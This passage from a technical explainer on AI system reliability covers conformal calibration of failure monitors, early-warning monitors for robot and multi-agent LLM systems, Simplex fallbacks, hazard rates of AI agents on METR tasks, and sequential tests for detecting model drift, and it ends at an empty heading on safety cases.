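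d = v × τ + v² / (2a) + margin

where v is the speed, τ is the delay before the brakes act and a is the deceleration. In Or's example, a warehouse robot moves at 1.2 metres per second, has a delay of 0.25 seconds, brakes at 1.6 metres per second squared and keeps a margin of 0.2 metres, so it needs 0.95 metres. If something blocks its view and it can rely on only 0.8 metres of clear floor, it is already too late to stop with that margin.

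Suppose a car at 65 miles per hour (29 metres per second) can see the first cone 100 metres ahead. Detection takes 0.5 seconds and switching to an automatic fallback takes 0.2 seconds, so the car travels 20 metres before it brakes. On a dry road, braking at 6 metres per second squared, it needs another 70 metres and stops 10 metres short of the cone, so the alarm is early enough. On a wet road, where it can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, it needs 126 metres in total, and the alarm is too late. The alarm is also too late if a driver has to take over, even on a dry road, because the car would travel about 80 metres during the average response time in simulator studies.

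### A threshold from 19 failures

If a monitor's score rises as a failure approaches, a lower threshold gives earlier alarms but also more false ones. In the earlier example, conformal calibration on 99 uneventful trips limited false alarms. Engineers can limit missed failures in the same way by calibrating on past failures.

Suppose engineers have recordings of 19 failures. For each one, they note the highest score the monitor reached while there was still time to act, and they set the threshold at the lowest of these 19 scores. The next failure is *exchangeable* with the earlier ones if its score is equally likely to take any rank among the 20. If so, the monitor misses it only when its score is the lowest, which has at most a 1 in 20 chance of happening. This limit holds even if the scores don't follow a bell curve or the monitor is poor.

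With N failures, the lowest miss rate that engineers can guarantee in this way is 1/(N + 1), so a bound of 1% requires 99 failures. These must be separate from the failures used to train the monitor, since a trained model usually gives familiar failures higher scores than new ones. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) shows the effect of this restriction with 25 recorded failures. A standard classifier had to keep ten of them back for calibration, so the lowest miss rate it could guarantee was one in 11. But the paper's own method could use all 25 for both training and calibration, and guarantee a miss rate of one in 26.

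Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, built warning systems of this kind for drivers and for a robot that grasps objects. In their driving example, a model predicts where the surrounding cars will go, and the warning depends on the predicted distance to the nearest one. They set the threshold from past cases where another car actually came too close. The guaranteed miss rate held in their tests, and in many set-ups fewer than 1% of safe situations triggered a warning.

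That low false alarm rate came from good predictions, because the guarantee covers only missed failures. The threshold depends only on the scores of failures. A monitor that produced random scores would still meet the guarantee, but it would raise an alarm on 95% of safe trips on average, because the lowest of 19 random scores is, on average, lower than 95% of all scores. Calibrating on safe trips has the opposite weakness of leaving the miss rate unbounded.

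### How the guarantee can fail

The 5% is an average over all the sets of 19 failures that the engineers might have recorded. If they record 19 obvious ones, the threshold will be too high. In about one calibration in seven, the resulting monitor misses more than 10% of future failures. To be 95% confident that their particular monitor misses less than 5% of future failures, the engineers would need to record 59 failures. Luo and colleagues accept the weaker guarantee because records of dangerous situations are expensive to collect.

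The bound also applies to each failure separately, so a monitor may miss several at once. Luo and colleagues point out that this matters little to a driver who will rarely be in more than one dangerous situation, but it may matter to a company with a large fleet. They found little correlation between missed warnings in two sets of driving data, but the correlation could be higher in a fleet of identical cars.

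Exchangeability fails when the future differs from the past, for example after an update or a move to a new city. If one future failure in five is of a kind missing from the 19 past failures, and the monitor misses all of those, its overall miss rate rises from 5% to 24%.

Acting on a monitor's alarms also changes the data available to recalibrate it. If a car brakes at every alarm, engineers can't tell which alarms would have preceded a failure. The failures that still happen are mostly those the monitor missed, so they are not a representative sample. Engineers may have to collect new examples in simulation, or on a test track with the fallback switched off.

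### Robots that follow instructions

Much current research on early warning concerns vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *SAFE* (2025) reports that these models succeed in 80% to 90% of attempts at tasks they were trained on, but in only 30% to 60% at new ones. Researchers can therefore record hundreds of failures without waiting years.

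The paper's monitor, also called SAFE, takes the numbers the robot's network computes just before it chooses a movement. A small second network turns them into a failure score. To train it, the researchers needed to know only whether each attempt had succeeded, not when a failed attempt went wrong. They calibrated a threshold on successful attempts and let it vary over time, because a score that is normal while a robot grips a pot may be a sign of trouble while it carries one.

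In the main simulated benchmark, the researchers kept three of ten tasks out of training. Averaged over four combinations of robot network and simulator, one version of SAFE had an AUROC of 0.82 on familiar tasks and 0.77 on new ones. The competing method that did best on new tasks had 0.81 on familiar tasks and 0.74 on new ones. AUROC doesn't measure whether a warning comes in time to be useful, because an alarm that sounds after the robot has dropped a pot can still raise the score.

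In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) count an alarm as early only if it comes at or before the mistake. They collected 3,180 simulated attempts, about half of which failed, and 399 attempts at eight tasks by a real robot arm, of which 254 failed. They used a commercial AI model to mark on the videos when each mistake became apparent, or when a human operator would have taken over.

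Their monitor also uses the robot network's internal numbers, but they left everything after the mistake out of its training. They reasoned that later images teach a monitor what a failed attempt looks like, but it needs to learn what comes before one. On the largest group of tasks, other ways of labelling the failed attempts reduced early detection by 24% to 50% on average.

Podolinsky and colleagues also let the user set both a maximum false alarm rate and a minimum share of failures that the monitor must detect early. A statistical test then accepts only thresholds that meet both limits with 90% confidence. If no threshold passes, the user knows before deployment that the monitor isn't good enough. The table shows average results from 14 runs, which differed in the tasks held back or in the random split of the data.

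| Limit on false alarms | Minimum early detection | Runs with an accepted threshold | Familiar tasks: false alarms, early detection | New tasks: false alarms, early detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15% | 7 of 14 | 5%, 39% | 10%, 27% |
| 20% | 35% | 7 of 14 | 10%, 58% | 16%, 37% |
| 30% | 45% | 7 of 14 | 15%, 68% | 25%, 51% |
| 50% | 65% | 10 of 14 | 31%, 85% | 59%, 78% |

With false alarms limited to 10%, no run had an acceptable threshold. On familiar tasks, every accepted threshold kept to both limits. The guarantee doesn't apply to new tasks. On those tasks, with the 20% limit, two of the seven accepted thresholds caused too many false alarms and three detected too few failures early.

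Two simpler methods, which calibrate only on successful attempts, did worse. With the same 20% limit, their false alarm rates on new tasks averaged 31% and 37%. But they had to provide a threshold in all 14 runs, while the joint method could skip the seven in which it found none. According to the paper's abstract, the joint method's limits held in up to 86% of runs on new tasks, compared with at most 21% for the others. The 86% is six of the seven runs in which the joint method found a threshold, and the full results give 29% for one of the simpler methods at the same limit.

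The real robot arm was harder to monitor. Podolinsky and colleagues averaged the early detection rate over all false alarm rates from 0% to 40%. A monitor that flagged attempts at random from the start would score about 20% on this measure. Their monitor scored 48% on familiar tasks. On a task left out of training, it scored only 26% and SAFE scored 25%, neither much better than chance.

Failures were also very common in these experiments. If only 1% of attempts failed, the familiar-task rates in the table's second row would produce about 18 false alarms for every timely warning. Most alarms about rare diagnostic errors are false for the same reason.

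### Looking one movement ahead

A scene can look normal just before a robot knocks over a cup, so *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) combines two scores. A detector scores the current camera image. A predictor takes the movement the robot is about to make, estimates how the scene will look to the detector afterwards, and scores that future scene. The monitor raises an alarm if either score crosses its threshold.

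The researchers tested the monitor on two robot networks, OpenVLA and π0, with 150 simulated attempts each at the ten tasks used in SAFE. At one setting, it detected 62 of OpenVLA's 75 failures but also raised false alarms in 21 of its 75 successes (28%). With π0, it detected 51 of 60 failures and raised false alarms in only three of 90 successes. The researchers had calibrated each of the monitor's two scores for a 15% false alarm rate, but either score can trigger an alarm, so the combined rate can reach 30% even if both calibrations hold.

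The predictor alone caught 17 of the OpenVLA failures, and the detector alone caught four. For π0, the predictor alone caught four and the detector alone caught nine, so the predictor was not always the more useful of the two.

To measure lead time, Liu and colleagues had another AI model estimate when each failure began. Averaged over five settings, alarms for detected failures came before that point by 8% of the attempt's length with OpenVLA and 4.5% with π0. A failed attempt lasted 535 frames, so at 20 frames per second, the rate Podolinsky and colleagues give for their simulations, the lead times are about two seconds and one second. These are averages, so some alarms came after the failure began. Failures without an alarm aren't counted.

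A monitor can easily warn early if false alarms don't matter. In the same test, an older method called Diff-DAgger detected nearly all of π0's failures and warned almost three times as far ahead as ReAP. Its published accuracy implies that it also raised an alarm in about 93% of successful attempts.

ReAP was less accurate on new tasks. Liu and colleagues report the average of the detection rate and the share of successful attempts without an alarm, for which 0.5 is chance. With OpenVLA, this score fell from 0.77 in the main test to 0.68 on three tasks left out of training. The next-best method scored 0.66, a gap smaller than the variation of about 0.07 between repetitions of ReAP. The researchers also calibrated the thresholds on other attempts at those three tasks, which an operator couldn't do before a robot first tried a task.

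On a real two-armed robot, the same measure was 0.71 for folding cloth, 0.90 for stacking plates and 0.80 for picking up cubes, with 40 attempts at each. The robot fails at stacking plates about a quarter of the time, so the 0.90 is based on roughly ten failures. Because the system recorded alarms without acting on them, the researchers could compare several monitors on the same attempts, but they couldn't test whether a warning would have prevented a failure.

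Computing time is a small part of the detection delay for these monitors. ReAP's detector takes 10 milliseconds per image, and its predictor adds 14 milliseconds to the robot network's own 67. Podolinsky and colleagues' monitor takes 0.12 milliseconds, but in their largest set of simulations the robot chose new movements every 400 milliseconds, so the monitor had nothing new to check in between. Some older methods, which use the robot's network to generate many alternative movements and then compare them, take more than 200 milliseconds per check.

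A warning of one or two seconds is probably enough to halt a robot arm, but whether that saves the task depends on what has already happened. Both studies measure warning time up to the point where a mistake becomes visible, and the robot's last chance to avoid the mistake may come earlier than that.

### Teams of language models

Early warning is also possible for software that does not control a physical machine. In a multi-agent system, several language models divide up a task, exchange messages and use tools such as a web browser. In *Dream2Discern*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to read the record of such a system's work so far and predict after every step whether the task will fail.

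The main difficulty was that few recorded runs had a known outcome. The researchers therefore slightly altered the monitor's weights during training, in whatever direction most increased its errors, and trained it to predict correctly despite the change. The resulting monitor had a weighted accuracy of over 90% on two collections of recorded runs, up to 11 percentage points better than the best competing monitor.

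In a side experiment, they changed one action or tool response in recorded runs and let the system continue from there. Among the continuations of failed runs, 86% of those with a verifiable outcome succeeded. This suggests that many of the failures were still avoidable at that point and that a warning could have helped, although some runs might have succeeded on a second try without any change. There is also more time to act than in a car, because an operator can usually pause the software between steps. But the warning has to come before any step that can't be undone, such as sending a payment.

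### Switching to the fallback

After an alarm, something has to take over, and engineers often use an arrangement called Simplex. A learned controller does the normal work while a monitor watches it. If the monitor detects danger, a switch hands control to a simpler controller that engineers have verified. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose Simplex for vehicles and robots that rely on large learned models in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*.

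An advantage of switching to a fallback is that nobody has to verify the learned controller. A reachability proof can establish the positions and speeds from which the fallback always stops safely, and the system has to switch before it leaves that set. The monitor only has to check whether the fallback would still work if the learned controller stayed in charge for one more step. It doesn't need to predict whether the learned controller will fail.

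In the earlier example, the car would brake once it came within about 91 metres of the cones, even if the learned controller was about to change lanes correctly. A switch this cautious may intervene often. Engineers can make it less cautious by giving the car a better fallback, such as one that can also change lanes.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) tested a switch of this type on a simulated highway. The car had to pass checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and reach its goal within its fuel budget. The researchers inserted faults into the planner's commands so that the car might skip a checkpoint or take a route that used too much fuel.

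Before the car carries out a command, the monitor predicts the next several steps. It rejects the command if any step would bring the car too close to another vehicle or the edge of the road, or make the trip impossible to complete. The fallback then keeps the car in its lane and slows it down. The car drove 108 trips with faults under each method in the table.

| Monitor | Trips completed | Faults detected | Average fallbacks per trip |
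|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% | 0 |
| Simplex, collision risk only | 44% | 0% | 1.4 |
| Trip rules, current state only | 44% | 41% | 30 |
| Collision risk and trip rules, several steps ahead | 73% | 59% | 5.4 |

The monitor that checked only the current state detected 41% of the faults, but the car completed no more trips than without a monitor. Tsai and Hariri explain that it often intervened when the trip was already in serious trouble. The Simplex monitor checked only for collisions, so it could not detect when the car was driving safely to the wrong place.

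The study is a favourable test for the new monitor, because the researchers designed both the faults and the rules for detecting them. In the main experiment, the planner was also a conventional program rather than a learned one. Even so, more than a quarter of the trips failed. The fallback was cautious, but the researchers had not formally verified it, so the results don't show how safe a complete Simplex system would be.

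### Checking the assumptions of a proof

A proof that the fallback stops in time depends on assumptions. In the car example, it assumes that the brakes can slow the car at 6 metres per second squared. If the road is wet and the real figure is 4, the proof is still mathematically correct but no longer applies to the car.

If a monitor detects a wet road early enough, the car can slow from 65 to 57 miles per hour, a speed at which it can again stop within 100 metres. Engineers can work out from the proof what to measure, and an alarm means precisely that the guarantee no longer holds. The car may still be safe at that moment, for instance because no lane ahead is closed.

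Zheng and colleagues recommend writing such assumptions into a contract for each component. The contract for a pedestrian detector might state the light levels, sensor quality and response time for which its output should be reliable. When a condition is not met, the detector should report "unknown" or "degraded" instead of presenting a doubtful answer as fact. Their paper is a research agenda and does not measure how many failures this would prevent.

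Some assumptions hold only with a certain probability. Suppose a proof of a safe stop relies on the car measuring the distance to the cones to within two metres, and conformal calibration shows that it does so in 95% of cases. The proof then guarantees a safe stop in at least 95% of cases, and safety in the other 5% needs separate evidence.

Other assumptions are hard to check in time. A car may not detect ice until its wheels begin to slip, when it is already in a bend. If the monitor uses the same camera as the learned controller, dirt on the lens can corrupt the input to both. A separate sensor avoids that problem, but the monitor still can't check an assumption that nobody wrote down.

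### When stopping is not safe

A fallback can be dangerous too. Let r be the chance of a crash if the system carries on after an alarm, and q the chance if it uses the fallback. If the crashes are equally harmful, the fallback makes sense only when r is greater than q.

Suppose that a car that keeps driving after an alarm crashes 1 time in 100. On a quiet street, where stopping causes a crash 1 time in 10,000, the car should stop. In a busy freeway lane, where a stopped car might be hit 1 time in 50, stopping would double the risk. To justify stopping there, the monitor's alarms would have to be right more than twice as often, so monitors need to be most accurate where the fallback is most dangerous.

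A less drastic response may carry less risk. The car could slow down and keep its lane, or move to the shoulder, and a robot could adjust its grip. In demonstrations by Podolinsky and colleagues, an alarm paused the robot arm, an outside controller moved the gripper slightly towards the right place, and the arm then completed the task. They showed only selected examples and did not measure how often this works.

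Choosing the right correction also requires knowing what is about to go wrong. The monitor outputs the three most likely kinds of failure. On new simulated tasks, the true kind was among these three 56% to 60% of the time, averaged across the kinds of failure, compared with 43% for random guesses. A correction based on the monitor's predictions would often address the wrong problem.

Sometimes a system reaches a point after which it has no safe way to stop. An aircraft on its take-off run reaches a speed at which it can no longer stop before the end of the runway, and a surgical robot can't let go of a blood vessel it has half cut. A useful warning has to come before that point, which may be minutes before the failure, so a monitor that gives one or two seconds of warning can't help. Operators have to rely on what they can know in advance, such as the weather or the condition of the sensors,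 and avoid the situation, as Waymo did when it kept its cars off freeways.

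## Does the risk of failure change with time?

Even without a reliable last-second warning, an operator may be able to tell that some periods are riskier than others. The constant-rate model treats the risk as the same at all times. But the risk can change during a single task, for example if an AI program's early mistakes cause later ones. It can also change over months of deployment, as real-world conditions become less like the system's training data.

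### Falling, constant and rising hazards

The survival function S(t) depends on how much hazard a system has accumulated by time t:

S(t) = e^(−H(t))

Here H(t) is the hazard rate added up over time. If the hazard rate is 0.1 per hour for two hours and 0.3 per hour during the third, H is 0.5 after three hours, and the probability of no failure, S(t), is e^(−0.5), or 61%. Conversely, the hazard rate at any moment is the speed at which S is falling, divided by S.

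Reliability engineers often describe a changing hazard with the Weibull distribution:

S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^k)

hazard rate = (k/s) × (t/s)^(k−1)

The number s sets the time scale, and the shape parameter k determines how the hazard changes with time. If k is below 1, the hazard falls, as it does for a batch of components in which the badly made ones break early. If k equals 1, the hazard is constant, and if k is above 1, it rises, as it does for a tyre that wears out.

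The table gives the probability of no failure for three systems that all have a 50% chance of lasting one hour.

| Shape k | 6 minutes | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (falling hazard) | 84% | 50% | 35% | 20% |
| 1 (constant hazard) | 93% | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| 1.5 (rising hazard) | 98% | 50% | 14% | 0.4% |

A one-hour test cannot distinguish a system with a constant hazard from one with a falling hazard if both are equally likely to fail within the hour. The system with the falling hazard is riskier on tasks shorter than an hour and safer on longer ones.

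### A half-life for AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, for example by writing and running code. METR, a research organisation, gives agents tasks of different lengths, which it measures by how long people take to complete them. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent that has not yet failed has the same chance of failing in each further minute of a task, measured by the time a person would need. The 50% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, is then a half-life, so an agent that succeeds at half of one-hour tasks would succeed at a quarter of two-hour tasks. The 80% horizon would be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent at the time,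 METR had estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to 0.32, given the noise in the data.

A constant hazard would make sense if a long task is a chain of small steps and failing at any one of them ruins the whole task. It would also suggest that agents recover poorly from their mistakes. People seemed to do better. They succeeded at about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours. With a constant hazard, their success rate at 12 hours would have been 6%, but it was above 20%.

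Ord changed his mind in February 2026, when he reported in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that Gus Hamilton had fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found k below 1 for every model. Most values were around 0.6, compared with 0.37 for people. For an agent with a one-hour horizon for 50% success, changing k from 1 to 0.6 reduces the horizon for 99% success from 52 seconds to 3 seconds.

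METR's own curve is log-logistic and fitted the data slightly better than the Weibull. According to Ord, its horizon for 99% success is 20 times as long as the Weibull's, so he calls such horizons deeply uncertain. A safety-critical use would depend on these horizons, or on those for even higher success rates.

### Mixed tasks imitate a falling hazard

An agent's hazard curve can fall even if the agent doesn't get safer as it works. Suppose an agent starts 1,000 long tasks, half with a constant hazard of 0.1 per hour and half with a constant hazard of 1 per hour.

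| Hours worked | Easy tasks still going well | Hard tasks still going well | Average hazard per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 452 | 184 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 409 | 68 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 370 | 25 | 0.16 |

The average falls from 0.55 to 0.16 because the hard tasks fail early and drop out. Ord warned of this effect in a 2025 footnote and noted that differences in ability between people could also explain the human curve.

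An operator does not always need to know which explanation is right. If a task of unknown difficulty has gone well for three hours, its expected hazard is 0.16 under either one. But the explanation matters if the operator is considering handing the rest of the work to a fresh copy of the agent. The handover would bring back the high initial risk if the hazard falls because the agent settles into the task, but it would make no difference if the hazard only appears to fall because the hard tasks have dropped out.

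In a November preprint, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Ruiqi Zhao (2026) proves that more data of the same kind cannot settle the question. In Zhao's model, each task has its own difficulty, and all tasks share one Weibull shape k. If an agent's 80% horizon on METR's curve is less than a quarter of its 50% horizon, the hazard within each task could be falling, constant or rising. If the ratio is above a quarter, only a rising hazard fits. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio is almost exactly a quarter.

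### What a second run adds

In the example above, the agent succeeds at 39.5% of three-hour tasks. Running each task twice helps to find out why.

| Explanation for the 39.5% | Tasks on which both runs succeed |
|---|---|
| All tasks are alike, and the hazard falls as the agent works | 16% |
| Half the tasks are easy and half are hard, with constant hazards | 28% |
| The agent always succeeds at some tasks and always fails at others | 39.5% |

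If all tasks are equally hard, success in one run doesn't change the chance of success in the next, so the probability that both succeed is 0.395 squared. If some tasks are easier than others, a success suggests that the task is easy, so the second run is more likely to succeed.

Zhao turns this into a way of estimating k. Two runs of a task accumulate twice as much hazard as one. If the hazard is constant, a single run accumulates the same amount on a task twice as long, so the 28% is also the success rate for single runs of six-hour tasks. If the hazard rises, a task less than twice as long is enough, and if it falls, the task has to be more than twice as long. In general,

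P(both runs succeed at length t) = P(one run succeeds at length 2^(1/k) × t)

Zhao applied this to two public releases of METR's data, which contain 170 and 228 tasks and largely overlap. No model had a 95% confidence interval that clearly indicated a falling hazard. In the older release, all five models with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes had intervals that indicated a rising hazard. For GPT-5, 1/k was about 0.3, so the chance that two runs of a task both succeeded was about the same as the chance that one run succeeded on a task only 1.2 times as long.

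The results from the newer release were less clear. To avoid counting runs that failed for a shared reason, such as a server problem, Zhao compared runs that METR had started at different times. Zhao could do this for only five of the ten leading models, and three of the five intervals pointed to a rising hazard. When Zhao used all pairs of runs but only tasks that METR had timed with people, none of the ten intervals did.

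These results depend on assumptions that the data cannot confirm:

- Runs of the same task are independent once its difficulty is fixed. If they tend to fail together for other reasons, the method is biased towards finding a rising hazard.
- The mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and METR did not choose which tasks to repeat in a way that distorts the mix.
- METR's log-logistic curve has the right shape.
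- A two-hour task is like the first two hours of a longer one.

The last assumption is the hardest to defend, because a ten-hour programming task is rarely a one-hour task with nine more hours of the same work. If the assumption is false, a k above 1 may mean only that difficulty for agents grows faster than the time people need. Zhao proposes testing agents on the same task at several lengths. Until someone does this, METR's data are not good evidence that an agent becomes more reliable the longer it works. Zhao used AI assistants for much of the mathematics and code, and reports having checked the results.

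### Failures observed step by step

METR's curves record whether an agent completed a task but not when it went wrong. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) recorded the step at which each failure happened in an artificial task based on the marshmallow test for children. At each of 20 steps, an agent could wait for a larger reward at the end or take a small one and stop, which counted as a failure.

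About one in six of 84,540 runs failed, and roughly 6% failed at the start. The hazard was much lower over the 19 steps that followed, averaging less than 1% per step. These rates are again averages over a mixture of agents, and the impatient ones dropped out first. The runs came from eight families of models, some of which failed mostly at the beginning, and from 64 sets of instructions, some of which told the agent to act like a child.

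The researchers also fitted a model that estimates the hazard separately for each step and adjusts for model family and instructions, though not for differences they did not record. In the first six steps, 43% of failing agents cited impulse or craving, compared with 16% in the last six, where fatigue and weighing of drawbacks were more common. Late failures may therefore have different causes from early ones, though an agent's explanation is not proof of why it acted. A task about marshmallows is also weak evidence of how often agents fail at real work.

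### Two years of self-driving tests

A system can fail many times over months of deployment and keep running, so engineers track the failure rate instead of waiting for a single failure. California's vehicle regulator has published suitable data. Companies that test self-driving cars there with a person at the wheel must report every *disengagement*, in which the driver takes over because the technology has failed or because continuing seems unsafe.

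Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, analysed the reports of four companies from December 2017 to November 2019. They modelled the rate for each car as

disengagements per day = λ₀(t) × thousands of miles driven that day

where λ₀(t) is the rate per thousand miles on day t. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, later fitted a simpler model to the same data, with a constant percentage change each month.

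| Company | Disengagements | Average per 1,000 miles | Change over two years (Hong and colleagues) | Change per month (Pan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.08 | from 0.1 to 0.05 | −2% (unclear) |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.12 | from 0.2 to 0.05 | −7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.23 | from 10 to 0.1 | −14% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.59 | none | +1% (unclear) |

The two analyses reach different conclusions about Waymo, even though Hong worked on both. Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as independent events would, perhaps because disengagements came in clusters or the cars changed routes. Pan and colleagues widened the margin of error to allow for this. Their result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 70% over the two years to a rise of nearly 30%, and they recommend continued monitoring instead of claiming progress.

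Two other entries need care. Pony AI's starting rate of 10 comes from two cars that drove very few miles. The curve that best fitted Zoox can describe a falling or constant rate but not a rising one, so it could not have shown a deterioration.

Even a clear decline in disengagements would be weak evidence that failures had become rarer, because test drivers can miss dangers or become less alert as the software improves. Pan and colleagues list missed hazards as a limitation and warn against adding crashes to disengagements as if they were the same kind of event. The data also leave out speed and road type, so a company could lower its disengagement rate by moving its tests from city streets to quiet suburbs.

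### Models that get worse with age

A trained model's parameters stay the same until someone changes them, so it does not wear out with use. Its failure rate can still rise if the operational profile changes, or if the correct output for the same input changes.

An early attempt to measure this was the work of Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*. They combined four standard types of model with 32 sets of data on weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices. For each of the 128 combinations, they simulated 20,000 deployments. In each one they trained a model on a year of data, tested it on data from a randomly chosen later date, and calculated

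relative error = mean squared error at the later date / mean squared error at deployment

The error grew with age in 91% of the combinations. Sometimes it grew gradually, but one neural network stayed accurate for about a year and then quickly got worse, while a simpler model remained accurate on the same data. In other cases the typical error hardly changed but the largest errors grew, so an operator who watched only the average would miss the change.

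Vela and colleagues had excluded data with abrupt changes, and they concluded that drift in the data cannot by itself explain or predict when a model will fail. But the 91% may exaggerate the problem. About a third of their datasets were share prices, and when a price doubles, the same percentage error produces four times the squared error. The models were also much simpler than those in today's cars and clinics, so the percentage and the speed of the decline don't apply to those systems. The warning that two models can degrade differently on the same data still applies.

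### Checking often without too many false alarms

An operator has to check repeatedly whether the error rate has risen, and each check can raise a false alarm. If a monthly test on new data has a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%. Checking after every case increases that chance further. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) showed in simulations that a standard test set to a 10% false alarm rate soon exceeds that rate when someone checks the result continuously.

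A *sequential test* avoids this, and one way to build it is as a bet. Suppose a program normally gets 1% of cases wrong. A bettor starts with $1 and bets that the rate has risen. After each wrong answer the money doubles, and after each right answer it shrinks to 98/99 of its value. At an error rate of 1%, the bet is fair:

0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × 98/99 = 1

By Ville's inequality, someone who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in c chance of ever reaching $c. If the operator raises an alarm when the balance reaches $20, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, no matter how often anyone checks the balance.

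If the error rate doubles to 2% at the start, the alarm comes after about 830 cases on average, compared with about 130 if the rate rises to 5%. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023) show in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* that the expected delay of a more general test also shrinks as the rise in error grows.

The bet is slow to detect a rise in the error rate if the program has first worked well for a long time. After 10,000 cases at the normal rate, the bettor typically has less than a trillionth of a dollar left, and would need almost 9,000 more cases to detect a doubling of the rate. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every case and raising an alarm when any test reaches the threshold. False alarms will then happen eventually, but with a threshold of $c, the average time until the first one is at least c cases. If the operator sets the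 threshold at $10,000, that average is at least 10,000 cases, and a doubling takes up to about 2,400 cases to detect.

The main method in their paper compares two error rates. Before deployment, the operator calculates an upper limit for the model's error rate from labelled examples. During use, a lower limit is updated with each new case and remains valid at all times. The alarm sounds when

lower limit in use > upper limit before deployment + tolerance

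The tolerance keeps the test from reacting to harmless changes. In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas altered images of handwritten digits and watched for a 10-point rise in errors. Moving the digits sideways or up and down, which a person would hardly notice, increased errors the most, while other, more obvious alterations had little effect. A monitor that only compared the images with the training data might have raised an alarm for every alteration.

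Rare failures are much harder to track. Detecting a doubling of the failure rate takes about 17 failures on average, whether the normal rate is one in 100 or one in a million, and rare failures take longer to accumulate. The invented robotaxi fleet normally drives into a closed lane once every five weeks. If that rate doubled, the bettor would need about 42 weeks to reach $20, and the software may have changed by then.

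### When true outcomes arrive late

All these tests need to know whether each output was right, and for a missed tumour that can take months.

Podkopaev and Ramdas's method keeps its bound on false alarms when outcomes arrive late or in batches, but the alarm comes later. Suppose a program reads 100 scans a day, each true diagnosis arrives 180 days after the scan, and the error rate doubles from 1% to 2%. The test needs about eight days' worth of scans to detect the change, so the alarm comes after about 188 days instead of eight. In that time the program makes about 190 more errors than at the old rate.

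The test can also mislead if the known outcomes don't represent all cases. Patients with a missed tumour may return with symptoms before anyone has confirmed that the other patients are healthy. The error rate among the earliest outcomes would then be too high, and the test could raise a false alarm. If radiologists check only the scans on which the program has low confidence, the test can't detect a rise in confident mistakes. An operator can avoid both problems by choosing some cases at random and running the test on them only when all their outcomes are known.

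Inputs, by contrast, are available immediately. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) combines a test that needs true outcomes with one that uses only inputs. Both tests score how strange each new case is, rank that score among the scores of past cases, and bet on the rank. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, so a bettor who expects unusually strange cases should not make money.

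Prinster and colleagues illustrate the method with a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening infection, and with artificial data in which the only input is the patient's age. They consider three changes:

- The hospital starts to treat more young adults, who were common in the training data. The input test notices, and the monitor gives past patients of that age more weight in the comparison, which avoids an unnecessary alarm.
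- Patients become much older than any in the training data. Reweighting cannot help because there are too few past cases to compare, so the monitor raises an alarm.
- A new strain of bacteria makes the disease more severe in children. The patients' ages are the same as before, so the input test finds nothing, but the test with true outcomes raises an alarm.

Together, the results therefore help engineers decide what to do. In the last example, they need new data on how the disease behaves, not more records of the old kind. But the hospital learns of the new strain only once it knows which children fell ill. The bound on false alarms also relies on the monitor using the right weights. Prinster and colleagues had to add a missing assumption to their theory after publishing it.

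### From detecting a decline to forecasting it

A sequential test detects a rise in the error rate only after the rise has begun, and by then someone may already have been harmed. To forecast a rise, an operator needs a pattern that will continue.

An operator with several years of past data can repeat Vela and colleagues' experiment on its own system and record how long each simulated deployment stayed accurate. These lifetimes give a survival function for the model. If 95% of the simulated deployments stayed within the acceptable error for six months, the operator might retrain every six months. But 20,000 simulations drawn from five years of data overlap heavily, so they contain far less information than 20,000 separate deployments. If no epidemic occurred in those five years, the survival function does not include the effect of one.

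Schedules can also help predict failures. A robotaxi company can use the road authority's plans to forecast how often its cars will fail at closed lanes. If crews will close twice as many lanes in July, the company should expect about twice as many of these failures that month, provided that the new closures resemble the old ones.

The company can also check that forecast quickly. Its fleet meets about 40 closed lanes a week, so a doubling to 80 would be obvious within a week, while a doubling in failures would take about 42 weeks to detect. Counting closed lanes would not reveal that crews had started arranging their cones in a way that the cars misread more often. Engineers would have to copy the new arrangements on a test track to find that out before the failures accumulate.

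## How is the evidence combined in a decision to deploy?

A robotaxi company may have a failure rate from a test track, a proof about its brakes and a monitor that usually works, but it must still decide whether its cars are safe enough for the public. Engineers connect such evidence to the decision with an argument called a safety case. *Quick Look At Redefining Safety* (Koopman, 2025) ties this argument to a specific application and operating environment, so a safety case for one city in dry weather does not support conclusions about another city in snow.

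### A safety case for closed lanes

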